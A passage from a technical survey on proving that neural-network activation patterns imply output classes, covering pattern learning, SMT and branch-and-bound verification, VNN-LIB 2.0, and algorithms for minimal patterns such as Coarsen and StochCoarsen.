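A pattern is defined as "δ-relaxed" if at least a share δ of the class's examples follow the whole pattern, but the algorithm checks each neuron separately. In the six-neuron example at δ = 0.8, every neuron passes, but only seven of the ten red points (70%) follow the whole pattern. Two points fail on the first neuron and another fails on the sixth.

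The gap is much larger with hundreds of neurons. In 2025 Geng and colleagues learned patterns at δ = 0.99 for an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons. The pattern for 0 fixes 751 of them, and each may exclude up to 1% of the training images. If every neuron excluded the full 1% independently, only 0.99⁷⁵¹ of the images would be left, or about one in 2,000. In fact 79.5% follow the pattern. The exclusions must therefore overlap heavily, which makes sense if an oddly drawn 0 puts many neurons in an unusual state at once. Many neurons probably also exclude far fewer than 1%. The patterns for 1 and 4 cover 75.0% and 77.5% of their training images. On a breast cancer dataset, two patterns learned at δ = 0.95 cover 78% and 83% of their training examples.

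The two papers' results on the test images differ somewhat. Coverage for the digit 0 at δ = 0.99 is 71.5% in the 2025 paper and 79.1% in the 2023 paper. The 2023 experiments used two MNIST networks, one with four layers and one with six, and the paper does not specify which network its counts describe.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their algorithm is approximate and leave more precise ones to future work. An exact method would have to choose which 1% of the examples to exclude so that the rest agree on as many neurons as possible, and the number of possible choices is enormous. The definition also does not determine a pattern by itself, since the empty pattern satisfies it at every threshold. The 2025 paper defines δ for each neuron separately, as the algorithm always did, rather than as a share for the whole pattern. In practice, then, δ controls how fine the pattern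 is, and one has to measure coverage separately.

### From on/off to numerical thresholds

On/off patterns treat a ReLU neuron the same whether its output is 0.01 or 50, which discards information that the network may rely on. In 2025, Gopinath and colleagues added numerical thresholds to Prophecy to keep more of this information. The training algorithm chooses each threshold along with the neuron it applies to. Thresholds also work in layers without ReLU, where values can be negative. Each threshold condition is still a linear inequality in the layer's values, so the region is a union of convex pieces in the input space, as with on/off layer patterns.

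Prophecy also offers more kinds of output property. A user can ask for rules that predict the network's output class, separate correct answers from wrong ones, or predict any yes/no label the user supplies. For a network that estimates aerofoil noise, for example, the label recorded whether the estimate was within 0.192 of the true value.

Gopinath and colleagues give three example rules for a small convolutional MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. A rule's precision is the share of the inputs that satisfy it that also have the predicted property. All three rules come from pure leaves, so their precision on the training data is 100%.

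| Rule predicts | Layer | Conditions | Support | Test precision | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a correctly classified 2 | 32 neurons | 15 on/off | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| a correctly classified 5 | 10 neurons | 12 numerical | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| a wrong answer | 32 neurons | 7 numerical | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for 5 looks by far the best, but the comparison is unfair because this rule constrains the last layer, whose ten neurons hold the scores of the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and the scores for eight of the other digits to be below limits of 1,778.3 or less, so 5 always beats those eight. Only 9, with a limit of 2,664, could still score higher. The rule therefore nearly restates the output property, which is the risk that the 2019 paper describes for layers near the output.

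No verifier can prove the rule for wrong answers from the network alone, because whether an answer is wrong depends on the true label, which the network does not contain. Such a rule can still serve as a warning sign. Gopinath and colleagues also tried rules of this kind on CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, where they generalized much less well to new images.

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) tested threshold rules more widely in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, using their own code adapted from Prophecy. They removed the inputs the network misclassified, trained a tree for each digit, and kept the pure rule that covered the most training images. On their first MNIST network, the ten rules have between 12 and 33 conditions. Their test precision ranges from 99.3% to 100%, and their coverage from 53% for the digit 7 to 90% for the digit 1.

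Six of these ten rules also use the scores in the last layer. The rule for 3, for instance, first requires the score for 3 to exceed 7.00. But the rules for 0, 6, 7 and 9 use an earlier layer, and their precision is also above 99%, so the high precision does not come only from using the scores.

Coverage varies much more than precision. Formica and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other MNIST networks, adding four groups of digits (such as "1, 4 or 7") to the ten single digits. Average coverage of test images was 60%, 76% and 82% for the three networks, while average precision stayed between 99.5% and 99.9%. When they retrained the third network on different parts of the data, average coverage changed by up to 10 percentage points and precision by about 0.2 points. A developer who wants rules that cover most of a class may therefore have to try several networks.

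### Many small patterns or one large one

A decision tree selects neurons that help separate the classes, so it never splits on a neuron that is on for every input. A frequency count is done for each class separately, so a neuron that is on for all ten digits enters all ten patterns, although it does nothing to distinguish them. This is one reason why the frequency patterns fix hundreds of neurons and the tree patterns often fix only a handful.

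The extra neurons make the pattern finer and therefore easier to prove, but they reduce its coverage because each may exclude some examples of the class.

Tree patterns in one layer cannot overlap, so an input follows at most one of them, and describing a whole class may take hundreds. The number depends on the network. In the ten-by-ten MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues found a pattern for 0 that fixes six neurons in the seventh layer and has a support of 5,333. The training set contains roughly 6,000 images of each digit. Class patterns from frequency counts can overlap, so one input may follow the patterns of two classes.

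Geng and colleagues distinguish the two approaches by purpose. A tree can capture many patterns in a layer and so explain that layer, while they want one dominant pattern across all layers that could define the class. A few tree patterns with high support are enough to split a long proof into shorter ones, but a list of several hundred rules is hardly better than the network itself as a statement of what the network should treat as a 7.

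None of these papers ran both methods on the same network, so it is hard to tell which covers more. For the digit 5, the frequency pattern at δ = 0.99 covers 677 of 892 test images (76%) and also matches one image of another digit. The Prophecy rule covers 78% and matches no images of other digits, but it uses the scores. For the digit 2, the Prophecy rule uses on/off states in a hidden layer and covers 18%, compared with 77% for the frequency pattern.

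### Why agreement with data is not proof

A pure leaf means that the dataset contains no counterexample, but the claim to be proved covers every possible input. Statistics can partly fill this gap. If someone chooses a pattern in advance and then finds n inputs that follow it, with no counterexamples among them, they can be 95% confident that the rate of counterexamples among similar inputs is below about 3/n. For the "clear of conflict" pattern, which has a support of 109,417, that bound would be about one in 36,000.

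For decision trees, though, the formula sets too low a limit on the exception rate, because the training algorithm chooses its patterns while fitting the data rather than in advance. It keeps splitting until no exceptions remain in the training data, and some of the last splits fit only chance features of the sample. The Prophecy rule for 2 has 917 followers and no exceptions in training, so the formula gives an exception rate below 0.33%. On the test images the rate was 5.3%, about 16 times that bound.

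Small datasets make this worse. Formica and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 450 labelled images on TaxiNet, a network that tracks the centre line of an airport runway. One rule for "no skid marks" was pure on the training images but had 0% precision on the test images. They explain that only five training images satisfied the rule.

Even a large sample only represents inputs like those in the dataset, but a proof must also hold for images that look like noise. The "clear of conflict" pattern had no exceptions in the data, but Gopinath and colleagues had to refine it twice before they could prove anything from it. They suggest adding the verifier's counterexamples to the dataset and retraining the tree so that the new patterns exclude them, though they note this may take too many calls to the verifier.

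The MNIST patterns at δ = 1.0 do well on the test images, but for any two digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. The network gives such an input only one class, so at least one of the two patterns does not imply its digit. Since this holds for every pair, at most one of the ten patterns is provable.

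## How does a solver prove that a pattern implies a class?

A solver proves that a pattern implies a class by showing that no exception exists. For each rival class, it searches for an input that follows the pattern and scores at least as high for the rival as for the intended class. A pattern for the digit 7 has nine rivals, so it needs nine queries. If the solver returns UNSAT for all nine, the pattern implies class 7, while a single SAT answer refutes the claim. If a query times out, the question stays open for that rival, but the results for the others still hold.

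The words "at least as high" matter because scores can tie. In the two-input network of Gopinath and colleagues, every input that switches both first-layer neurons off scores zero for both classes. A solver that searched only for a strictly higher score would find no exception for either class, and would wrongly conclude that the pattern implies both class 1 and class 2. Geng and colleagues require the implied class to score strictly higher than every other class, so ties count as exceptions. In Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues search only for another class with a strictly higher score, so their proofs allow ties.

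### How a pattern simplifies the network

In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU neuron by two variables, its weighted input sum and its output. The weighted sums are linear equations, which the simplex algorithm (a standard method for linear constraints) handles well. The link between the two variables, output = max(sum, 0), is harder to handle because it isn't linear. A naive solver tries both states of every neuron, which for n neurons can mean 2ⁿ separate linear problems. Reluplex instead lets variables violate these links temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when the repairs don't succeed. In Katz and colleagues' experiments, the search could ignore many of the neurons altogether.

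A pattern settles the state of each neuron it fixes, so the solver can replace that neuron's link with linear constraints:

| Neuron in the pattern | Constraints | Cases to consider |
|---|---|---|
| free | output = max(sum, 0) | 2 |
| on | output = sum, sum ≥ 0 | 1 |
| off | output = 0, sum ≤ 0 | 1 |

Geng and colleagues make this replacement themselves before they call Marabou. Marabou has a similar optimization, but the user can't control when it applies. In one of their examples, a network with three hidden neurons, fixing two of them leaves at most two linear problems instead of eight.

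In larger networks, a pattern greatly reduces the worst-case number of linear problems, but this alone doesn't make the proof manageable. The 2025 pattern for the digit 0 fixes 751 of 1,024 neurons and leaves 273 free, which cuts the number from 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) to 2²⁷³ (about 10⁸²).

Proofs can still finish because the constraints on the fixed neurons also limit the free ones. In the two-input network, the pattern "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" doesn't specify N₂₁ or N₂₂, but it forces N₂₁ on and N₂₂ off, as the pencil-and-paper proof showed. The solver can derive this from the linear constraints, so it doesn't need to split before it returns UNSAT.

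The table's constraint for "on" is slightly inaccurate because it allows a sum of exactly zero, while "on" means a sum above zero. A proof under this looser constraint is still valid, because it covers the pattern's region and a little more. But the solver may return a false counterexample from the edge of the region. For example, the input (−1, −1) gives N₁₁ a sum of 0 and N₁₂ a sum of −2, so it meets the constraints for "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" and produces a tie, but N₁₁ is actually off. Running the network on the counterexample reveals the error, and a strict inequality or a small margin avoids it.

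The difficulty of the problem depends on how many neurons the pattern leaves free. A complete signature fixes every neuron, so the solver needs only one linear program for each rival class. At the other extreme, a pattern that fixes no neurons, combined with a box of inputs, gives the ordinary verification problem, which is NP-complete.

Geng and colleagues tested the effect of a pattern on one MNIST image of a 1, with a time limit of ten minutes. When they let every pixel change by up to 0.2 and used no pattern, Marabou found counterexamples for three rival digits and timed out on the other six. When they added the coarse pattern for 1 (δ = 1.0), Marabou could rule out two rivals. With the finer pattern (δ = 0.99), it ruled out all nine, both with and without the limit on pixel changes.

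### Branch and bound

Many current verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, use branch and bound to handle the neurons that remain undecided. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The verifier first computes a rough outer estimate of the network's possible outputs. If the estimate contains no violation, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier runs the real network on the suspected counterexample. If this is a false alarm, the verifier picks a neuron and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, for which the estimates are tighter.

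The example is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 whose output should never fall below −2.5. The verifier summarizes each estimate as a margin, which is positive if the estimate proves the property. The estimate for the whole problem has a margin of −2.1 and is a false alarm. Splitting one neuron gives two estimates with margins of −2 and −1.8, which are also false alarms. Splitting each of these again gives four cases. Two have a margin of 0.4, which proves them, one has −0.3 and is a false alarm, and one has −1.4 and contains a real counterexample. After seven estimates, the verifier has therefore shown that the property is false.

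Zhang and colleagues reduce this to five by working on the case with the worst margin first. Across 690 verification problems, their method was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR10. It helps most when the property is false, since the verifier has to go through all the cases anyway when the property is true.

Each case in a branch-and-bound search is an activation pattern combined with the original limits on the input. The search proves a property for one pattern after another until the patterns cover the whole input region. A pattern learned from data makes many of the splits in advance, but it keeps only one side of each, so the proof doesn't apply to inputs on the other side.

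### Checking only the later layers

For a layer pattern, the solver can use a check that needs less computation because it ignores the earlier layers. The check treats the pattern's layer as the input to a smaller network. Off neurons are zero, on neurons can have any positive value, and free neurons can have any value from zero upwards. If the smaller network predicts the class for all such values, the pattern implies the class, because every input that follows the pattern produces values within these ranges. If it doesn't predict the class for some of them, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no input that produces those values.

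In the last hidden layer this check needs no solver. Write vᵢ for the output of neuron i, wᵢ(c) for its weight in the score of class c, and b(c) for that class's bias. The lead of class c over a rival j is

y(c) − y(j) = Σᵢ (wᵢ(c) − wᵢ(j))·vᵢ + b(c) − b(j).

Neurons fixed off add nothing to the sum. For the check to pass, every other neuron, whether on or free, must have at least as large a weight for c as for the rival. Otherwise, because the pattern sets no upper limit on the neuron's output, a large enough value would make the lead negative.

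The biases also matter, because the outputs of the on neurons must be positive but can be arbitrarily small, so the lead can get as close as one likes to b(c) − b(j). If the rival has the larger bias, the check fails. If the biases are equal, the check succeeds only when at least one on neuron has a larger weight for c, since otherwise the scores could tie.

These conditions are very restrictive because they must hold for all rivals. Each neuron that is not fixed off must have its largest weight in the score of class c. In a network with ten classes, if the largest weights are spread evenly, the pattern would have to fix about nine tenths of the layer's neurons as off. Class c must also have the highest bias, so unless there are ties, at most one class can pass the check, whatever the pattern.

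A similar limit applies when the check starts from an earlier layer. The pattern always allows that layer's values to be arbitrarily close to zero. If the remaining layers assign one class, without a tie, when all those values are zero, the check cannot prove any other class. On/off states are too weak for this check because they do not record the size of each neuron's output. In the full network, the earlier layers restrict which sizes can occur together, and a proof often depends on these restrictions.

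The two-input network avoids the problem with biases because all of them are zero. Its lead is y₁ − y₂ = 2·N₂₁ − 2·N₂₂. For the pattern "N₂₁ on", the short check fails because it allows values such as N₂₁ = 1 and N₂₂ = 5, which give class 2. No input produces these values, since N₂₁ and N₂₂ are never on together, but proving that the pattern implies class 1 requires the whole network. Adding "N₂₂ off" reduces the lead to 2·N₂₁, which is positive, so the short check succeeds. The extra condition excludes no inputs, so the finer pattern has the same region and a much easier proof.

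For their 2019 experiments, Gopinath and colleagues modified Reluplex so it could constrain neurons inside the network. A query can then include the earlier layers, which rules out combinations of values that no input can produce but gives the solver more neurons to decide. For a pattern in the fifth layer of an ACAS Xu network, the short check, which omits the earlier layers, deals with only the 50 neurons in the layer above. The four layers below contain another 200.

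### What happens after a counterexample

A counterexample shows that the pattern's region is too large, so the natural response is to fix more neurons. Gopinath and colleagues do this in up to two steps, always within the same layer:

1. They look at all the examples in the dataset that follow the pattern and fix every further neuron whose state is the same for all of them.
2. If the solver finds another counterexample, they choose one example that follows the pattern and fix every neuron in the layer to its state for that example.

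If the proof still fails, they discard the pattern. Fixing the shared states excludes none of the known examples, because all of them agree on those neurons, but copying the states of a single example excludes every example that differs from it in even one neuron of the layer.

The counterexamples can also be useful. On the small MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues found images that follow the same pattern as a normal digit but get a different class. They regard these as potential adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from an ordinary input but are classified differently.

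The paper's main ACAS Xu proof concerns the fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict", with a reported support of 109,417. Reluplex proved a version of this pattern within five minutes, after two strengthening steps. The support almost certainly belongs to the original pattern, not the proved version, because the paper's table of patterns taken directly from the decision tree lists 109,147, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped.

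Gopinath and colleagues do not give the support of the proved version, and their description of that version is ambiguous. Two strengthening steps suggest that they copied the states of a single example, which would fix all 50 neurons in the layer. But they also write that they strengthened the pattern by constraining 48 neurons. If 48 is the total, the proved version probably fixes only shared states and keeps the full support. If they added 48 neurons to two that were already fixed, the support could be far smaller. The support is at least 195, because they later proved that a region containing 195 of the dataset's inputs lies entirely inside the strengthened pattern. The available evidence therefore places the support between 195 and about 109,000.

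They also tested the 3,600 closed patterns extracted from the same region. All passed, taking about one minute each on average. Each of these patterns fixes all 200 neurons in the first four layers, which leaves few neurons undecided. The proofs would take about 60 hours if run one after another, compared with five minutes for the strengthened layer pattern. However, some other closed patterns with high support reached the 12-hour time limit.

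The 3,600 proofs are compatible with the counterexample to the original layer pattern. The solver proved the property on 3,600 of the convex pieces that make up that pattern's region, so the counterexample must lie in another piece.

### Prophecy's boxes

The 2025 version of Prophecy limits the search in another way. For each class, Gopinath and colleagues take the rule with the highest support and collect the training examples that satisfy it. Across these examples, they record the smallest and largest values of each pixel and each neuron in the rule's layer. Marabou then searches for exceptions only within these ranges.

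The boxes make a proof much easier because, unlike on/off states, they give a lowest and a highest value for each on neuron and each neuron that the rule leaves free.

However, the proof covers only part of the rule's region. If a corner pixel is black in all the supporting examples, the box requires it to be black, so the proof doesn't cover an image where that pixel is grey, even if the image satisfies the rule. The proof covers a new image only if the image satisfies the rule and its pixels and the layer's values fall within the boxes.

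If Marabou finds an exception or times out for a rival class, Prophecy tries again with smaller regions. It first sets every neuron in the layer to its exact value for one example and keeps the box of pixels. If that fails, it fixes the pixels to that example too. Gopinath and colleagues note that this last attempt is certain to succeed, but it adds no information, since running the network on the example gives the same answer.

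The attempt before it is hardly more informative, because it fixes all of the layer's values and the output depends on the input only through them. Only a proof with the original boxes covers inputs that produce different values in the layer. The 2019 method of copying an example's on/off states still leaves something to prove, because the neurons' outputs can vary in size.

Gopinath and colleagues report two proof attempts on their small convolutional MNIST network. The solver proved the rule for 5 with the original boxes in 15 seconds. That rule constrains the ten scores directly, so this speed isn't typical of rules on hidden layers. The rule's 78% coverage on the test images is an upper limit for the proved region.

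The rule for 2 is a better test because it uses on/off states in a hidden layer. With the original boxes, Marabou proved that the digits 4 to 9 can never score higher than the digit 2, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. About 5% of the test images that satisfy this rule either show another digit or are 2s that the network misclassifies. If the network gives any of these images a class other than 2, the rule is false on its full region, and a solver could not prove it there even with unlimited time.

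Prophecy can also check properties other than classes. For the network that estimates aerofoil noise, the true value for a new input is unknown, so a solver can't prove that the estimate is accurate. Gopinath and colleagues instead check whether the output always stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen in the supporting examples. A proof of this would rule out estimates far outside that range, but the remaining estimates could still be inaccurate.

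### Verifiers and the VNN-LIB format in 2026

Researchers who wanted to verify a pattern have usually had to work with one particular solver, because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common file format for verification queries, allows conditions only on a network's inputs and outputs, not on its hidden neurons. The format's maintainers announced version 2.0 on the *vnn-list* Google Group in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the new version's syntax and precise meaning.

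The new version has a `declare-hidden` command, which names the values at a chosen point inside the network so that a query can state conditions on them, as it does on inputs and outputs. An activation pattern becomes a list of such conditions, one for each fixed neuron. The format also has strict inequalities, which can express "on" exactly. Its "or" can combine all nine rivals into a single query. The standard defines what a query means but leaves the method of answering it to the solver, so a given solver may not accept these queries.

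Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. According to Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, a team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois won in 2024 for the fourth year in a row. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. To compare speed and scalability, the organizers run every tool on standard hardware, with settings chosen by the tool's developers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool's rank is only indirect evidence of how well it would handle patterns, since problems written in version 1.0 of the format can't constrain hidden neurons.

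Exact analysis remains difficult even with better tools. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) states that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of "unstable" neurons, those that could be either on or off for the inputs in question. For networks with too many of them, NNV3 instead offers a probabilistic guarantee based on sampled inputs. An activation pattern directly reduces the number of unstable neurons, so it can keep an exact proof feasible in more cases, but the proof then covers a smaller region.

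### Bugs and rounding errors

A SAT answer is easy to check by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer has no such test, so one has to trust the solver. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) points out that verifiers sometimes contain bugs that make their answers unreliable, even when the underlying algorithm is correct.

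One remedy is to have the solver record its proof so a separate program can check it. A version of Marabou does this by recording a tree of all the splits it made. The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and recording it takes a lot of memory and prevents the solver from using some of its shortcuts. A pattern should help here too, since the solver never has to split the neurons that the pattern fixes.

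Elboher and colleagues propose shrinking the proofs by merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The full proof then combines a proof that the smaller network has the property with a proof that this result carries over to the original. They describe the method in detail but have not yet measured how much it shrinks the proofs.

Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use, because many solvers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Roy and colleagues decided not to exclude such solvers from the new standard. A user who declares a query's numbers as "real" lets the solver reason with exact numbers and acknowledges that the result may not hold for the network as it runs.

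Developers often round a network's weights to make it smaller. Tumlin and colleagues model this by letting each weight vary within a small interval. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers, they allowed errors of 0.2% in the weights of one layer, about what 8-bit storage produces. NNV3 proved that the class stays the same for 69 of 100 test images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. NNV3 does not yet model the rounding that occurs when the calculations also use low-precision numbers.

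Activation patterns are sensitive to rounding in a way that other properties are not. If a neuron's exact weighted sum is a tiny positive number, the computer may round it to zero. The neuron is then on in the proof but off in the running network, so the same input can follow a pattern in one but not the other. A proof could allow for this by loosening each of the pattern's conditions by more than the largest possible rounding error and requiring the class to win by a similar margin.

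## How few neurons can a proved pattern fix?

A pattern learned from data often fixes more neurons than its proof needs, which can make its region smaller than necessary. Researchers try to free as many neurons as they can while the solver can still prove the pattern. The neurons still fixed also indicate which parts of the network the proof relies on.

### Minimal patterns and smallest patterns

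A proved pattern is minimal if freeing any one of its neurons allows a counterexample. Gopinath and colleagues define minimality this way, while Geng and colleagues require every strictly coarser pattern to allow a counterexample. The two definitions are equivalent, because a counterexample allowed by freeing one neuron is still allowed when we free more.

A network can have minimal patterns of different sizes for the same class. In the two-input network, "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off" and "N₂₁ on" are both minimal for class 1, because the proof fails if any neuron in either pattern is freed. The first fixes two neurons and the second fixes one, so a minimal pattern need not be the smallest.

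There may also be no minimal pattern. In the earlier network with a single hidden neuron, A, even the pattern "A on" includes inputs of class 2, so no pattern proves class 1. A search also finds no minimal pattern if it starts from a class pattern that the solver refutes.

To find the smallest pattern, one could test every pattern that fixes one neuron, then every pattern that fixes two, and so on. Geng and colleagues describe this method, called Refine, in a longer version of their 2025 paper and show that it can need up to 2^N − 1 solver calls for N neurons. The 751 neurons in the frequency pattern for the digit 0 give about 70 million combinations of three. The practical methods therefore look for a minimal pattern, even though a smaller one may exist.

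### Iterative relaxation

The 2019 method of Gopinath and colleagues, iterative relaxation, starts from a single input that has the desired output property. It has four steps:

1. Compute the input's signature and ask the solver whether it implies the property. If it doesn't, add the property's own inequalities to the signature's, return the result and stop.
2. Free every neuron in the last hidden layer and check again. If the proof still holds, free the layer before it too, and continue backwards until the solver finds a counterexample.
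3. Restore the layer whose removal broke the proof. Gopinath and colleagues call it the critical layer.
4. Free the neurons of the critical layer one at a time, and restore a neuron whenever the proof fails without it.

For the input (1, −1) in the two-input network, the method makes five calls:

| Call | Neurons still fixed | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off | proved |
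| 2 | N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off | proved |
| 3 | none | counterexample |
| 4 | N₁₂ off | counterexample, such as (−1, 0) |
| 5 | N₁₁ on | counterexample, such as (1, 0.9) |

The first hidden layer is critical and the method can't free either of its neurons, so it returns "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off".

The number of calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer. A call is one complete check of the property, which may require a separate query for each rival class. The example network has four layers, including input and output, and at most two neurons per layer, so the limit is six. An ACAS Xu network has eight layers and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, so the limit is 58. Testing all 300 neurons separately would take 300 calls.

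Freeing whole layers saves calls, but the result is then minimal only among closed patterns. Suppose the method starts from (1, 0) instead of (1, −1). That input's signature is N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on, N₂₁ on, N₂₂ off. Freeing the second layer admits (4, 3), so the second layer is critical. Within it, the method can free N₂₂ but not N₂₁, so it returns "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ on, N₂₁ on", even though "N₂₁ on" is enough by itself. The method never tries to free N₁₁ or N₁₂ alone, because a pattern that fixes N₂₁ without them would not be closed.

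The result is minimal among closed patterns. In a fully connected network, every neuron feeds into all the neurons of the next layer, so a closed pattern that frees a neuron below the critical layer must also free the whole critical layer. Step 2 already found a counterexample with that layer free.

The order in which the method tests the neurons of the critical layer can change which minimal closed pattern it finds, although Gopinath and colleagues remark that the order does not matter. Every order leads to a minimal closed pattern, but if two neurons are always on together and either is enough for the proof, the method frees whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

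The number of neurons a pattern fixes and the pattern's support both depend heavily on the starting input. For the ten-by-ten MNIST network, Gopinath and colleagues list 22 closed patterns, which fix between 11 and 100 neurons. One pattern for the digit 6 and one for the digit 2 both fix 11 neurons, all ten in the first layer and one in the second, but the pattern for 6 has a support of 3,904 and the pattern for 2 has a support of only four. One pattern for the digit 9 has a support of one and fixes all 100 neurons, so relaxation freed none of them.

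### Three methods for class patterns

Geng and colleagues start from the frequency pattern of a whole class instead of one input's signature, and they can free any neuron in any layer. They compare three methods, Coarsen, StochCoarsen and OptAdvPrune, on a breast cancer classifier with 128 hidden neurons and on the MNIST network with 1,024. The table gives the number of neurons each pattern fixes, with solver calls in brackets.

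| Class | Starting pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | OptAdvPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, class 0 | 102 | 31 (102) | 42 (47) | 61 (1) |
| Breast cancer, class 1 | 93 | 32 (93) | 45 (41) | 54 (3) |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 751 | 480 (751) | 532 (33) | 618 (15) |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 745 | 491 (745) | 559 (27) | 630 (18) |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 712 | 506 (712) | 562 (25) | 699 (21) |

Coarsen's smallest patterns fix about a quarter of all hidden neurons in the breast cancer network and nearly half in the MNIST network. The appendix also lists the other seven digits, but six of them have the same sizes and call counts as 0, 1 or 4. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the MNIST evidence is little more than the three digits in the table.

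### Coarsen

Coarsen goes through the neurons of the starting pattern one by one. It frees a neuron, uses Marabou to check whether the pattern still implies the class, and fixes the neuron again if it doesn't. This takes one Marabou call per neuron, so the call counts in the table equal the sizes of the starting patterns.

If the solver always answers correctly, a single pass of Coarsen is enough to reach a pattern from which no other neuron can be freed without admitting a counterexample. Coarsen and StochCoarsen adapt algorithms that *Learning Minimal Abstractions* (Liang, Tripp and Naik, 2011) developed for checking ordinary software, and that paper's proof also applies here. Suppose Coarsen keeps a neuron because freeing it admits a counterexample. Later steps only free more neurons, so freeing that neuron from the final pattern would still admit the same counterexample.

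The order in which Coarsen tests neurons affects the result. Starting from the signature of (1, −1) and testing from first to last, it frees every neuron except N₂₁ and returns "N₂₁ on". Testing from last to first, it frees both second-layer neurons and returns "N₁₁ on, N₁₂ off". Both results are minimal, but the second fixes twice as many neurons. The 480 neurons for the digit 0 also come from one order, and another order might have left fewer.

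Geng and colleagues gave Marabou five minutes per query and kept a neuron whenever its query timed out. Some of the 480 neurons may therefore be unnecessary, and the paper does not report how many Coarsen kept because of a timeout. The argument for a single pass also no longer holds, because a timeout provides no counterexample that would rule out freeing the neuron later. The final pattern is still proved, but it is minimal only relative to the time limit.

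Timeouts probably become more common as the search proceeds, because each freed neuron gives the solver another state to decide. If each of the 751 calls for the digit 0 were a single query, they could take up to 63 hours at five minutes per query.

The smallest pattern that can be proved also depends on which claim the solver checks. In the longer version of the paper by Geng and colleagues, a proof can cover either the whole region of the pattern or only the part inside a norm ball. The second kind of proof is easier, so it may work with a pattern that fixes fewer neurons. The published paper defines only the claim about the whole region, but neither version specifies which claim Marabou checked in these experiments.

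### StochCoarsen and the retention probability

StochCoarsen tries to free many neurons with one solver call. In each round, it keeps each neuron of the current pattern with probability θ and frees the rest. If the solver proves the resulting pattern, the search continues from there. If not, the method returns to the previous pattern and draws again.

The choice of θ involves a trade-off, which Liang and colleagues analyse as follows. Suppose that some minimal pattern consists of s of the N neurons in the starting pattern. A random draw keeps all s of them with probability θˢ, and it then passes the check. On average, it therefore takes at most 1/θˢ draws to get one success. Each success shrinks the pattern by a factor of roughly θ, so the search needs about ln N / ln(1/θ) successes. Multiplying the two gives the approximate number of calls:

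(1/θˢ) · ln N / ln(1/θ)

With s = 31 and N = 102, as for class 0 of the breast cancer network, keeping half of the neurons (θ = 0.5) would require about two billion draws to succeed once. Keeping 99.9% of them makes almost every draw succeed, but each success frees so few neurons that the total is nearly 4,800 calls.

To find the best value in between, write x for 1/θ, so that the expression becomes xˢ · ln N / ln x. Its derivative with respect to x is zero when s · ln x = 1, which means

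θ = e^(−1/s).

At this value, a draw keeps all s neurons with probability 1/e, or about 37%, and the expression becomes e · s · ln N. Liang and colleagues add s + 1 calls for a final pass over the remaining neurons, which gives an upper limit of

e · s · ln N + s + 1

on the expected number of calls. This grows in proportion to s · log N. For s = 31, the best θ is about 0.968. (In the version of this proof by Geng and colleagues, success and failure have changed places, because Liang and colleagues write 0 for a proved query and Geng and colleagues write 1.)

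The limit is useful only if s is much smaller than N, as it was for Liang and colleagues. They wanted to know where in a Java program an analysis must track details to rule out bugs in which two threads access the same data at once without coordination. One program had 4,754 places where they could add detail, and they needed only 27. For these numbers, the formula gives about 650 calls instead of 4,754. Across all their experiments, between 0.4% and 2.3% of the possible details were enough.

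Class patterns need a far larger share of the neurons. Coarsen kept 30% of the starting neurons for class 0 of the breast cancer network and 64% for the digit 0. For the digit 0, with s = 480 and N = 751, the formula gives about 9,100 calls, 12 times as many as Coarsen needs. For a starting pattern of this size, the formula gives fewer calls than Coarsen only if fewer than about 40 neurons are necessary.

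Yet Geng and colleagues report only 33 calls for the digit 0. The formula is an upper limit, so it allows this result but doesn't explain it. With s = 480, the recommended θ is 0.998, so a draw frees one or two neurons. Even if all 33 draws had succeeded, the pattern would fix about 700 neurons, not 532.

The experiment must therefore have freed many more neurons per draw. One likely reason is that s is unknown in advance, so Geng and colleagues adopt a rule from Liang and colleagues that adjusts θ during the search. It lowers θ after each success and raises it after each failure, so that about 37% of draws succeed. At that rate, 33 calls include about 12 successes, each freeing about 18 neurons on average. But the chance that such a draw keeps any particular set of 480 neurons is about one in a million. So either many different sets of neurons are enough for the proof, or Coarsen kept many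 neurons that the proof does not need.

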